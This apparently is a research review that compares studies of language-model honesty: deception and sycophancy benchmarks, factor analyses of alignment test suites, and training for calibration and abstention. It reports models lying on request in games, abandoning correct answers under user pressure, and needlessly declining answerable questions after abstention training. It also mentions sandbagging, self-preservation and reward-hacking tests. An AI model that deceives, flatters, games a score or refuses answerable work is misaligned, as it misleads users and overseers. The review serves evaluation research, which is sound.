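Self-knowledge combines refusing unanswerable questions with correctly answering questions the model knows. Non-deceptiveness combines two tests of sycophancy with two of lying for a purpose. In one lying test, the model must mislead a burglar or help one mislead the police. In the other, it plays a werewolf in a party game and must hide its identity. Consistency covers whether a model's answers stay the same when the prompt's spacing or wording changes, whether it endorses its own earlier answers, and whether it keeps an answer when the user proposes a wrong one. Sycophancy resistance therefore appears under two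 of the three dimensions.

| Model | Self-knowledge (higher is better) | Deception (lower is better) | Consistency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 55.7 | 96.3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 54.2 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.3 | 63.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.5 | 64.2 | 41.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.7 | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6 | 49.2 | 29.4 |
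| Mistral 7B | 59.4 | 74.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 53.1 | 52.0 | 72.2 |

If we rank the models from most to least honest on each dimension, their ranks on self-knowledge and consistency correlate at 0.60, and their ranks on non-deceptiveness and consistency at −0.37. Self-knowledge and non-deceptiveness correlate at −0.85, so the models that ranked higher on self-knowledge usually ranked lower on non-deceptiveness.

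General ability probably explains much of this. Chern and colleagues note that models scored well on part of the self-knowledge dimension mainly by getting more questions right, since they rarely admitted not knowing. Ability has the opposite effect in the deception tests, because a model needs some skill to deceive on request. Llama 2 13B lied in only 6.8% of the werewolf games, against 97.5% for Llama 3 70B, largely because it kept revealing that it was a werewolf. In the burglar test, the smaller Llama 2 models sometimes announced that they were laying a false trail and then failed to lay one. Chern and colleagues attribute these low rates of lying to weak reasoning, not honesty.

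The deception score also counts lies that many people would excuse. GPT-4o always tried to mislead a burglar about which object was worth stealing, but never helped a burglar mislead the police. Either deception would count as the same kind of failure in the average.

Scores on the three sycophancy tests do not rise and fall together either. In one test, the user claims an identity, such as being a mathematician, while stating something false. In another, the user states a preference for one answer. In the third, classed as a consistency test, the user challenges the model's answer and suggests a wrong one. Across the nine models, the rank correlations for the three pairs of tests are −0.23, 0.00 and 0.03. Llama 3 70B was the second most resistant to a stated preference but the worst at keeping its answer under challenge, which it did 33.6% of the time. This fits Huang and Zhang's later result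 for the same two kinds of pressure on moral judgements.

Nine models are too few to establish that any of these correlations is near zero, and five of the nine belong to the Llama family. The −0.85 correlation is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but it reflects the tests more than honesty. Averaging these dimensions into one honesty score would partly cancel out the effect of ability and hide the disagreement among them.

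### What models say about themselves and what they do

Accurate self-report is harder to compare with the other components because its score depends on them. A model that says it resists sycophancy reports accurately only if it does resist it. Some researchers have therefore asked models to describe themselves and checked whether the descriptions predict the models' calibration and sycophancy.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models two questionnaires designed for people. One measures the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other measures self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of a goal. Each model answered every item 27 times, three for each combination of three system prompts and three randomness settings. The models then did tasks adapted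 from psychology. For calibration, they answered factual questions and gave their confidence. For sycophancy, they judged a moral dilemma, then judged it again after the user argued for the opposite answer.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. People with high self-regulation tend to be less overconfident, and so did the models. Conscientiousness is also linked to less overconfidence in people, but it was linked to more in the models. Higher self-rated agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the six large models and less in the six small ones.

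Han and colleagues also told the models to play an agreeable character. The models' self-rated agreeableness rose so reliably that the runs with this character could be identified from it. How often the models gave in to the user changed little, and the change was not consistent across three wordings of the instruction. This is some evidence against the idea that the character a model plays governs all its behaviour, but it is weak evidence against the account of Marks and colleagues, because they describe what training does to a model's character and the experiment used only a prompt. Agreeableness is also a broad trait, and an agreeable person need not change their mind about a moral dilemma.

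Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether poor questionnaires explained the earlier result. Because broad traits such as the Big Five rarely correlate with specific behaviours above about 0.20 even in people, the researchers used a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions towards that specific action. Each question named the task the model was about to do. They ran 11 models on four tasks, including calibration and sycophancy, first with the questionnaire and the task in one conversation and then in separate ones.

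When self-reports and behaviour were measured in the same conversation, a model's stated attitude correlated with its behaviour at 0.67 on the calibration task, and its stated intention correlated with its behaviour at 0.47 on the sycophancy task. No Big Five trait had an average correlation above 0.07 with behaviour on either task. When they were measured in separate conversations, the calibration correlation was still 0.53, but the sycophancy correlation fell to −0.07.

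The collapse for sycophancy appears to come from the questionnaire. Filling it in adds a view about yielding to others to the conversation, and the model then tends to act on that view. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by comparing the same model's behaviour with and without the questionnaire under about 54 matched conditions. Sycophancy scores in the two versions correlated at −0.02, so the conditions that made a model more sycophantic after the questionnaire didn't generally do so without it. For Qwen 235B the correlation was −0.96, an almost complete reversal. The corresponding average for calibration was 0.45.

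Models also differed greatly, which the averages don't show. With all four tasks pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clear positive link between self-description and behaviour in separate conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's self-descriptions were negatively correlated with its behaviour (−0.53) even within one conversation.

These correlations are within each model. They show whether conditions that make a model describe itself as well calibrated also make it better calibrated, but they don't show whether models that report on themselves accurately are better calibrated than other models. If one disposition controlled both a model's self-descriptions and its conduct, the link should hold for sycophancy as well as for calibration. It held only for calibration, and Kocielnik and colleagues call that result provisional because the design of the calibration task prevented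 them from running one of their checks.

If sycophancy scores depend as much on what comes earlier in the conversation as these reversals suggest, two studies that ask different questions before measuring sycophancy may rank the same models differently. This noise would make a real correlation between sycophancy and calibration or lying look weaker.

### Sycophancy through successive stages of training

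Finished models from different developers differ in many aspects of data and method, which confounds comparisons between them. Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of one model saved at successive stages of training, and comparing these avoids part of the problem. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations turns it into an assistant, and preference training then rewards the replies that people or other models prefer. If the honesty behaviours share a source, their scores should tend to move together from one checkpoint to the next.

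*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracks three kinds of sycophancy, with one test for each, in three model families with published checkpoints. Answer-flipping is the rate at which a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. Opinion sycophancy is the rate at which it agrees with a user who has just described their views on politics, philosophy or language research. Social sycophancy covers flattering or evasive personal advice, such as siding with a poster whom an online community judged to be in the wrong. Higher percentages below mean more sycophancy.

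| Kind of sycophancy | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-flipping | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
| Answer-flipping | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 67.9 |
| Answer-flipping | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
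| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 74.0 |

In all three families, supervised fine-tuning reduced answer-flipping on factual questions but increased sycophancy about users' opinions and personal conduct. Differences in testing may explain part of the change, because base models do not hold conversations reliably. Yang and colleagues gave base models a plain question-and-answer format in the social test and had to filter out incoherent replies.

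The scores moved less consistently in the next stage, preference training. It raised all three in OLMo 3, by 2 to 4 points, and none in SmolLM3. In Tülu 3, it lowered answer-flipping by about 6 points and raised opinion sycophancy by about 7. Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to know where sycophancy comes from, and they conclude that it is largely in place before preference training, although most earlier work attributes it to that stage.

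Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed 13 checkpoints from five model families and separated two reasons why a model might change its answer. A user's suggestion can have a strong influence on the model, or the model can have held its original answer only loosely. They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability that the model assigned to each option. The model's lead for its own answer â over a suggested answer x is

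$$\mathrm{gap}=\log p(\hat a)-\log p(x),$$

and the push of a suggestion is the amount by which it reduces this gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

For example, suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the wrong one 0.10. The gap is log 8, or 2.08. After the user says they think the wrong answer is right, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, so the gap falls to 0.69, a push of 1.39. The model keeps its answer. A second model that starts at 0.50 and 0.30 has a gap of only 0.51, so the same push would make it switch. The two models' flip rates would differ even though the suggestion influenced both equally. Comparing flip rates before and after training can be misleading for the same reason, since training tends to make models more confident in their answers.

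With this measure, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims that appeared in the prompt before the question, and both the base models and their later versions gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The second behaviour is giving up an answer already stated when the user objects. When the objection was only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every later checkpoint dropped them more often than its base model did, however firmly it held them. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later models gave up firmly held answers almost as often as loosely held ones. A model weighing the objection as evidence should have given up the loosely held ones more often.

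The two studies seem to disagree about base models, which flipped more than their successors in Yang and colleagues' test but less in Yao and colleagues'. Differences between the tests could explain this. Yang and colleagues escalated their objections in four steps, from a simple contradiction to an argument with citations, and used a language model to judge the written replies. Yao and colleagues used a single bare objection. A base model that flips when given citations for a wrong answer may be deferring to a claim in the text, which Yao and colleagues found models already do after pretraining. This remains a guess without a test of both kinds of objection on the same checkpoints.

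Both studies nevertheless indicate that sycophancy resistance does not develop as one behaviour. A training experiment that reports a single sycophancy score could therefore show transfer, harm or no effect, depending on which kind of sycophancy it measured.

Neither checkpoint study tests lying under pressure, calibration or accurate self-report, so the two provide no evidence on whether sycophancy resistance rises and falls with these components. Yao and colleagues' gap comes closest to a calibration measure because it uses the model's own probabilities, but calibration also requires comparing those probabilities with how often the model is right. Many of the checkpoints are public, so other researchers could run the missing tests on them. Even if lying and sycophancy fell at the same training stage, that would not show that one change caused the other, because each stage uses a large mixture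 of data that may contain examples of both.

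## Factor analyses of large alignment test suites

The studies of restraint, sycophancy and self-description compared two or three kinds of behaviour at a time. Two teams have given language models several dozen alignment tests, covering honesty and topics such as harmful requests, privacy and acceptance of human control. They asked how much of the difference between models a single number can capture. Because even 33 tests make 528 pairs, both teams summarised the correlations between tests with principal component analysis.

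### How one number can summarise many tests

Take four invented models with scores on three tests.

| Model | Non-deception | Sycophancy resistance | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 74 | 73 |
| B | 70 | 58 | 51 |
| C | 50 | 62 | 49 |
| D | 50 | 46 | 67 |

The researcher first standardises each test's scores, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others. Non-deception and sycophancy resistance correlate at 0.60, and calibration correlates with each of them at 0.20.

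The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most between models, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. If R is the table of correlations, the weights w and the component's variance λ solve

$$R\,w=\lambda\,w$$

for the largest possible λ. Here the weights are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.36. Model A gets 0.66 × 1.0 + 0.66 × 1.4 + 0.36 × 1.27, or about 2.0, and model D gets about −1.3. Three standardised tests have a total variance of 3 and the component's variance is 1.71, so it captures 57% of the variation. Each test also has a loading, which is its correlation with the component. The loadings are 0.86 for non-deception, 0.86 for sycophancy resistance and 0.47 for calibration.

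The first component can capture 57% of the variance whether the tests agree or conflict. If we reversed the calibration scores, so that the best-calibrated model became the worst, it would still capture 57%, but the calibration loading would be −0.47 and the average correlation between the tests would fall from 0.33 to 0.07. A large first component can therefore reflect a trade-off, so we also need the signs of the loadings and the average correlation to tell whether the tests agree.

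Even random scores produce a first component that explains some of the variance, because the weights are chosen to maximise it. To measure this effect, a researcher shuffles each test's scores among the models separately, which destroys any real relation between tests, and recomputes the component. Repeating this many times gives the null interval, the range that contains 95% of the shuffled results. Only a result outside this interval is evidence of shared structure.

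Factor analysis, a close relative, treats each score as the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the test. If a single factor f is behind all the tests, model i's standardised score on test j is

$$x_{ij}=\ell_j f_i+e_{ij},$$

and the correlation between any two tests j and k is the product of their loadings, $\ell_j\ell_k$. In the example that gives loadings of 0.77, 0.77 and 0.25. They are lower than the component's loadings because each test helps to make up the component, an effect that shrinks as the number of tests grows. With three tests there are three correlations and three loadings to choose, so one factor fits almost anything. It takes at least four tests for the one-factor model to fail, which is where Spearman's tetrad criterion comes in.

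### OpenAI's 33 tests on 13 models

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used this method before a training experiment to find out whether alignment tests have anything in common. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they collected the scores of 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 tests. The models include small, fast, reasoning and coding versions. The honesty tests include AbstentionBench (questions a model should decline), DeceptionBench, a set of sycophancy questions published by Anthropic, and OpenAI's own tests of deception, factuality, sycophancy and missing information. The analysis did not include MASK, and its list of topics has no calibration test.

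The average Spearman (rank) correlation between tests was 0.107. This is above the null interval of −0.019 to 0.029 from 10,000 shuffles, so the tests correlate more than expected by chance. But the correlation is weak, and a model's rank on one test usually does little to predict its rank on another. The first principal component captured 28.2% of the variation, above its null interval of 15.3% to 20.8%.

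The two figures together suggest uneven structure. For k tests with an average correlation of r, a plain sum with equal weights captures a share of

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

of the total variance. For 33 tests at 0.107 that is 13%, less than half of what the first component captures with its chosen weights. Some of the gap is noise, since any single pair of tests can correlate at 0.5 by chance across 13 models. The rest must come from some tests agreeing much more closely than others.

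Jagadeesh and colleagues found such groups. AbstentionBench agreed strongly with the internal test of missing information, and Anthropic's sycophancy questions agreed with the internal test of harmful sycophancy. EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both measure whether a model games the scoring of a task, did not agree strongly with each other.

Four of the tests most associated with the first component concern honesty under pressure or honesty about oneself: internal deception, DeceptionBench, harmful sycophancy and claims of real-world experience (presumably whether a model claims to have done things it could not have done). The list also includes factuality, a professional health benchmark and the composite score from the team's own test of "beneficial traits". Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name either abstention test. This would fit the mixed view, in which lying and sycophancy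 go together while abstention belongs to another cluster, but it is weak evidence because the list gives only examples and does not give the size of each association.

The composite of beneficial traits correlated with the other tests at 0.25 on average, and with DeceptionBench at 0.84. Within the composite, downside-aware planning (spotting hazards early and taking risky actions in reversible steps) tracked DeceptionBench best, at 0.91, ahead of truthfulness. As the highest of several correlations, 0.91 is probably a slight overestimate, but it suggests that what the models share is broader than honesty. The correlations could also reflect general improvement across releases. Trait scores rose from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and when a developer improves many things with each release, they will all be correlated.

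### A reliable total from 33 tests

The reliability formula for a sum of tests gives 33 × 0.107 / (1 + 32 × 0.107), or about 0.80, which is respectable by the usual standards of psychological testing.

But a reliable total can mix unrelated tendencies, as the total for the twenty invented tests in two groups did. Here, three unrelated groups of 11 tests, with correlations of 0.34 within each group and zero between groups, would give the same average correlation of 0.107 and the same reliability of 0.80.

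Jagadeesh and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving out one test at a time, computing the first component from the rest, and measuring how well it predicted the models' ranks on the missing test. The average correlation was 0.288, with a null interval of −0.098 to 0.097. The component therefore predicts tests that were not used to compute it, although a correlation of 0.288 corresponds to only about 8% of the variation in ranks.

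This check is limited because the suite contains several tests for the same purpose. When the researchers left out one sycophancy test, they could still predict its results partly from the other. A stricter check would leave out all the sycophancy tests, or all the honesty tests, and predict their results from the remaining tests.

### A general factor in 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, report a much stronger result. They work at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, and tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Most scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user asks for help pitching a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. When the model points out the loss, the user brings up WeWork and Uber, and then mentions a co-founder from a well-known start-up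 programme who approves of the numbers. The model passes if it sticks to its assessment.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 against written criteria. Averaging the scores for each behaviour gave a table of 24 models by 37 behaviours. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.540, and 95.3% of the pairs correlated positively. The first principal component captured 60.2% of the variation, and the second captured 7.8%. The first component's variance was 22.28, while in random data of the same size it exceeded 5.34 only 5% of the time. Petrova and Burden call the first component a general alignment factor and compare it to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

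Behaviours close to three of the four honesty components load heavily on the factor. The loadings are 0.955 for refusing to deceive, 0.885 for resisting sycophancy and 0.873 for giving truthful information. Accurately representing one's capabilities and limitations, the suite's closest match to accurate self-report, loads at 0.963. The suite has no separate category for calibration.

Other kinds of honesty load less heavily. Avoiding lies by omission has a loading of 0.689, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) has a loading of 0.232. However, nearly every model scored close to the maximum on sandbagging, which by itself would keep its loading low. Only self-preservation has a negative loading, at −0.113.

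If a single factor accounts for the correlations, the expected correlation between two behaviours is the product of their loadings. This gives about 0.77 for truthfulness and sycophancy resistance, and about 0.81 for truthfulness and privacy, which loads at 0.927. The factor therefore connects the honesty behaviours no more closely to one another than to protecting personal data. If it reflects a disposition at all, it is something like general good behaviour, of which honesty is one part.

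### Why one suite shows a strong factor and the other a weak one

| | Jagadeesh and colleagues | Petrova and Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13 from OpenAI | 24 from nine developers |
| Tests | 33, from many sources | 37 behaviours in one suite |
| Average correlation | 0.107 | 0.540 |
| Share captured by an equal-weight sum | 13% | 55% |
| Share captured by the first component | 28.2% | 60.2% |
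| Upper limit from random data | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| Reliability of the total | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Some of the difference between the two results probably comes from the range of models tested. Petrova and Burden's overall scores run from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, which are in both panels, score 4.53 and 4.28. Correlations shrink when the models are alike, because the differences that remain are mostly specific to each test. An average correlation of 0.54 means that roughly 0.54 of a test's variance is shared with the other tests and 0.46 is specific to that test. If the standard deviation of the shared tendency were only about a third as large among OpenAI's models, the shared variance would fall to 0.055 and the average correlation to 0.055 / (0.055 + 0.46) = 0.107. The same tendency could therefore produce both results, provided OpenAI's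 models really are that much alike.

The strong factor may also mainly reflect differences between developers. Anthropic's three models are all in the top four, and Mistral's three are at the bottom. Closed models average 4.05 and open ones 3.41. Companies that train against lying, sycophancy and privacy leaks separately could produce such a factor without any transfer, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across objectives could explain theirs. Because their 24 models come from only nine developers, they also provide fewer than 24 independent observations. Subtracting each developer's average before computing the correlations would show how much of the factor remains, and their published scores make this possible. OpenAI's study avoids this problem by holding the developer constant, but that also removes most of the range among models.

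Petrova and Burden's use of a single judge may also inflate their correlations. If a reply's general manner, such as its tone or caution, affects every score Claude Opus 4.5 gives it, models with a pleasing manner will seem good at everything. This effect would have to be large to explain the whole result. If the true average correlation were 0.3, it would have to increase the variance of each test by about half to bring the average to 0.54.

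The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with average human ratings on 50 scenarios, each rated by five people. On about 450 conversations, its scores correlated at 0.77 with those of GPT-5.2 and at 0.72 with those of Gemini 3 Pro. All three judges rated the Claude models higher than the others, by 0.34 to 0.39 points, so the judge's favouritism towards its own family doesn't explain the ranking. These checks don't rule out that a general impression of each conversation influenced the scores, because people and other models could form the same impression.

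The worry is more serious because people and the judge often reached similar scores for different reasons. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.69 on which desired behaviours a reply showed, but only 0.11 on which problematic ones it showed. A judge that scores the specific behaviour should agree with people about what went wrong. A fairer test of the factor would have one judge score lying and another score sycophancy, then check whether the scores still correlate.

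The scenarios have much in common. In many of them, a model passes by holding firm while a user pushes harder, whether the user wants flattering financial projections or a way into someone else's account. The highest correlation in the suite, 0.936, is between refusing to deceive and resisting a gradual escalation of improper requests. Both may depend on noticing pressure and not giving way. OpenAI's 33 tests come from many research groups and use different formats and graders, so shared testing methods can explain less of the correlation among them.

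A company choosing between models from different developers can use the strong factor whatever causes it, since a model that resists flattery will probably also leak less personal data. The factor is much weaker evidence about how training one behaviour affects the others. A developer training one honesty behaviour in its own model would be better guided by the smaller correlations within OpenAI's family, though these don't establish causation either.

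### Capability as a rival explanation

More capable models may do better on alignment tests simply because they are more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the researchers behind MASK, named the problem of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. It found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. One of them is TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. According to Ren and colleagues, TruthfulQA scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated misconceptions more often, and then rose as models grew larger still. Scores on Machiavelli, which measures harmful conduct in text-based games, correlated negatively with capability.

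Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this explanation by averaging each model's standardised scores on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering, then removing from every alignment score the part that this average predicted. The mean correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, still outside its null interval, and the reliability of the total would fall from 0.80 to 0.69. The leave-one-out correlation fell from 0.288 to 0.165. Capability therefore accounts for perhaps two-fifths of the agreement, which was already weak.

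The first component hardly changed and explained 28.8% of the variation after the adjustment. This share can stay high while the average correlation falls, because the component reflects trade-offs between tests as well as agreement. Internal deception, harmful sycophancy and factuality still loaded positively on it. The adjustment used only three capability tests, so some of the remaining agreement may come from ability.

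Across the 19 models that had both scores, Petrova and Burden report a correlation of 0.72 between their factor and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many capability benchmarks. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variation in the factor. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so the share of variation explained could be anywhere from about 16% to 78%.

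They did not repeat the analysis with capability removed, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If capability is related to truthfulness and sycophancy resistance only through the general factor, its correlations with them are 0.72 × 0.873 = 0.63 and 0.72 × 0.885 = 0.64. Controlling for capability then lowers the correlation between the two behaviours from 0.77 to about 0.62. On that assumption, capability explains a fair part of the factor, but most of the link between truthfulness and sycophancy resistance remains. Differences between developers, or the judge, could still account for what remains.

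In the MASK results, by contrast, models trained with more computing power were more accurate and less honest. Ren and colleagues concluded that design decisions and later training probably matter more for honesty than the capabilities a model gains in pretraining. Petrova and Burden tested newer models and used a judge's ratings to score honesty, while MASK compares a model's statement with its own belief. Either difference could explain the opposite results.

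When two honesty tests correlate with capability in opposite directions, ignoring capability can hide a real connection between them. Suppose calibration correlates with capability at 0.6 and non-deception at −0.6, and the two correlate with each other at 0.3 among equally capable models. Across all models, their correlation is then 0.3 × 0.64 − 0.36, or about −0.17. A study that didn't adjust for capability would report this weak negative correlation and miss the positive one.

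In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tested the base versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, at seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Between the smallest and the largest, the share of answers that matched a view the user had just stated rose from 61% to 96%, mostly on political questions. The share of false answers on TruthfulQA fell from 53% to 12%. Answers that expressed risky dispositions, such as wanting power or resisting correction, stayed between 37% and 48% at every size. Larger models in this family are both more truthful and more sycophantic, so truthfulness and sycophancy resistance would be negatively correlated across a panel of models that differ mainly in size.

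These models had no assistant training and were scored by the probabilities they gave to two answer letters. The 2,000 sycophancy items come from only 55 questions. As Canale points out, a false answer on TruthfulQA can be an honest mistake, so the data do not show how scale affects lying.

Canale also trained small add-ons to correct each problem and measured the effect on the others. Averaged over the sizes, training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 percentage points, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy changed both rates by 2 points or less. Each figure comes from one training run per size and compares the model before and after training, with no matched control. All the tests used the same two-choice format, so part of the 16- and 14-point drops may come from practice at choosing between two letters.

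## Training calibration, abstention or sycophancy resistance alone

Canale trained models on one behaviour and then measured others. Few experiments on a single honesty behaviour do this. Most train a model to be calibrated, to abstain or to resist sycophancy, and then test only whether the improvement holds across subjects or question formats, so the effects on other honesty behaviours remain mostly unmeasured.

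### Predicting whether the model knows

In an early experiment of this kind, Kadavath and colleagues gave a language model an extra output that estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The training target is the share of the model's sampled answers that are right, so a question it answers correctly in 7 of 10 attempts has a target of 0.7.

After training on trivia questions alone, a model could partly separate the arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities on these tasks were badly calibrated. P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, also rose when the prompt included a helpful document, although the training had used only questions without documents.

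The model might have learned how hard questions are in general, rather than what it knows itself. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" presents its findings in the hope that they will help others study how honesty generalises when developers train models for something other than imitating human writing. Its experiments all concern what a model knows. P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, is also separate from its reply, so a model could give a P(IK) of 0.1 and still state an invented answer with no warning.

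### Admitting ignorance

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, trained Llama 2 Chat 13B to answer the questions it knew and to apologise for not being able to answer the rest. They first had the model answer each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times. If at least one answer was right, they counted the question as known and used a right answer as the training target. Otherwise the target was a stock apology. A second version trained on all ten answers, with the wrong ones replaced by the apology, so a question the model got right nine times out of ten appeared with nine right answers and one apology.

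They included a good control, a copy trained on the same 8,000 questions with the correct answer in place of every apology. They also tried telling the original model that it could decline. The table shows how often each model declined questions that neither it nor the original model answered correctly, and how often it declined questions that the original model had answered correctly.

| Version | Trivia: declines when it lacks the answer (%) | Trivia: declines needlessly (%) | New question set: declines when it lacks the answer (%) | New question set: declines needlessly (%) |
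|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 19.8 | 5.0 |
| Control training | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| One target per question | 47.7 | 9.9 | 31.0 | 9.8 |
| All ten samples | 67.7 | 15.9 | 64.7 | 24.4 |

Ordinary training on the same questions did not teach the model to abstain, so the gain came from training it to abstain. The behaviour also carried over to the new question set, but the model was more often needlessly cautious there. The version that abstained most often declined almost a quarter of the new questions that the original model had got right. On 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known, the same version declined 86.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the original.

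Yang and colleagues set the other components aside. They assumed that a model which knows an answer will generally give it unless a prompt, extra training or a special context makes it do otherwise. MASK's pressure prompts are such contexts, so this assumption excludes the cases in which abstention training might reduce lying. The study also excluded calibration, even though one of its variants trained the model to open its answers with phrases like "I'm about 90% confident". Comparing those percentages with the model's accuracy would have measured its calibration.

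### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Supervised training on confidence needs a target number for every question, and that number is only an estimate. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with reinforcement learning, which makes the model's better-rewarded replies more likely. The model answers a trivia question, and a program checks the answer against the reference. With the answer fixed, the model then gives a confidence from 0 to 10, and training rewards only this number. If q is the confidence as a fraction, the reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, before some rescaling.

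This rule pays best when the model reports its true chance p of being right. The expected reward is

$$p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

and its slope with respect to q, which is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. For a question the model has a 60% chance of getting right, stating 60% earns −0.67 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.98. The occasional wrong answer at 90% costs more than all the right ones gain.

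After training, Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error on held-out trivia questions fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 0.59 to 0.86 (random guessing would give 0.5). On medical exam questions, which weren't used in training, calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, calibration error didn't improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

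A separate classifier that read the model's internal states did about as well on the trivia questions, with a calibration error of 0.019. So much of the information about likely mistakes was already inside the model, and training taught the model to put it into words. Because the training never rewards or penalises the answer itself, it gives little direct reason to expect that a model that learns to report this internal estimate truthfully will also become more truthful about its other internal states, including its beliefs under pressure. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested calibration, AUROC and accuracy in their main experiments, but not lying, sycophancy or self-report about conduct. Their models were small, at 3 to 9 billion parameters.

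### When abstaining beats guessing

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, rewarded abstention with a simpler rule. A right answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. If the model has a chance p of being right, a guess earns on average

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1.$$

If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, guessing is better than abstaining only when the probability p of being right is above 0.5. A guess averages −0.4 at p = 0.3 and +0.4 at p = 0.7. If abstaining also scored −1, as it does when a reward counts everything except a right answer as a failure, guessing would be better even at p = 0.01, with an average of −0.98 against −1.

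If the reward for abstaining is a, the break-even point is (1 + a)/2, which is 0.25 for a = −0.5, 0.5 for a = 0 and 0.75 for a = 0.5. Wei and colleagues tried all three values, and the model abstained more as a rose, as the formula predicts. It abstained on 15.4% of questions at a = −0.5, 24.0% at a = 0 and 33.7% at a = 0.5, while wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%.

The training algorithm accounts for p only indirectly, by sampling several replies to the same question and comparing each reply's reward with the group's average. If a group has one abstention (reward 0) and one wrong answer (−1), the average is −0.5, and training makes abstention more likely. If it has one abstention and one right answer (+1), the average is +0.5, and training makes abstention less likely. Training therefore pushes the model towards "I don't know" mainly on questions where its attempts tend to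 fail.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and gave it retrieved documents. Training with a reward that treats abstention as failure serves as a nearly matched control.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Control reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Abstention reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

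Compared with the control, the abstention reward halves the wrong answers but lowers the rate of right answers by 3.7 points. It seems to improve everything when compared with the untrained model, but the extra right answers in that comparison come from training on the task, which the control also had.

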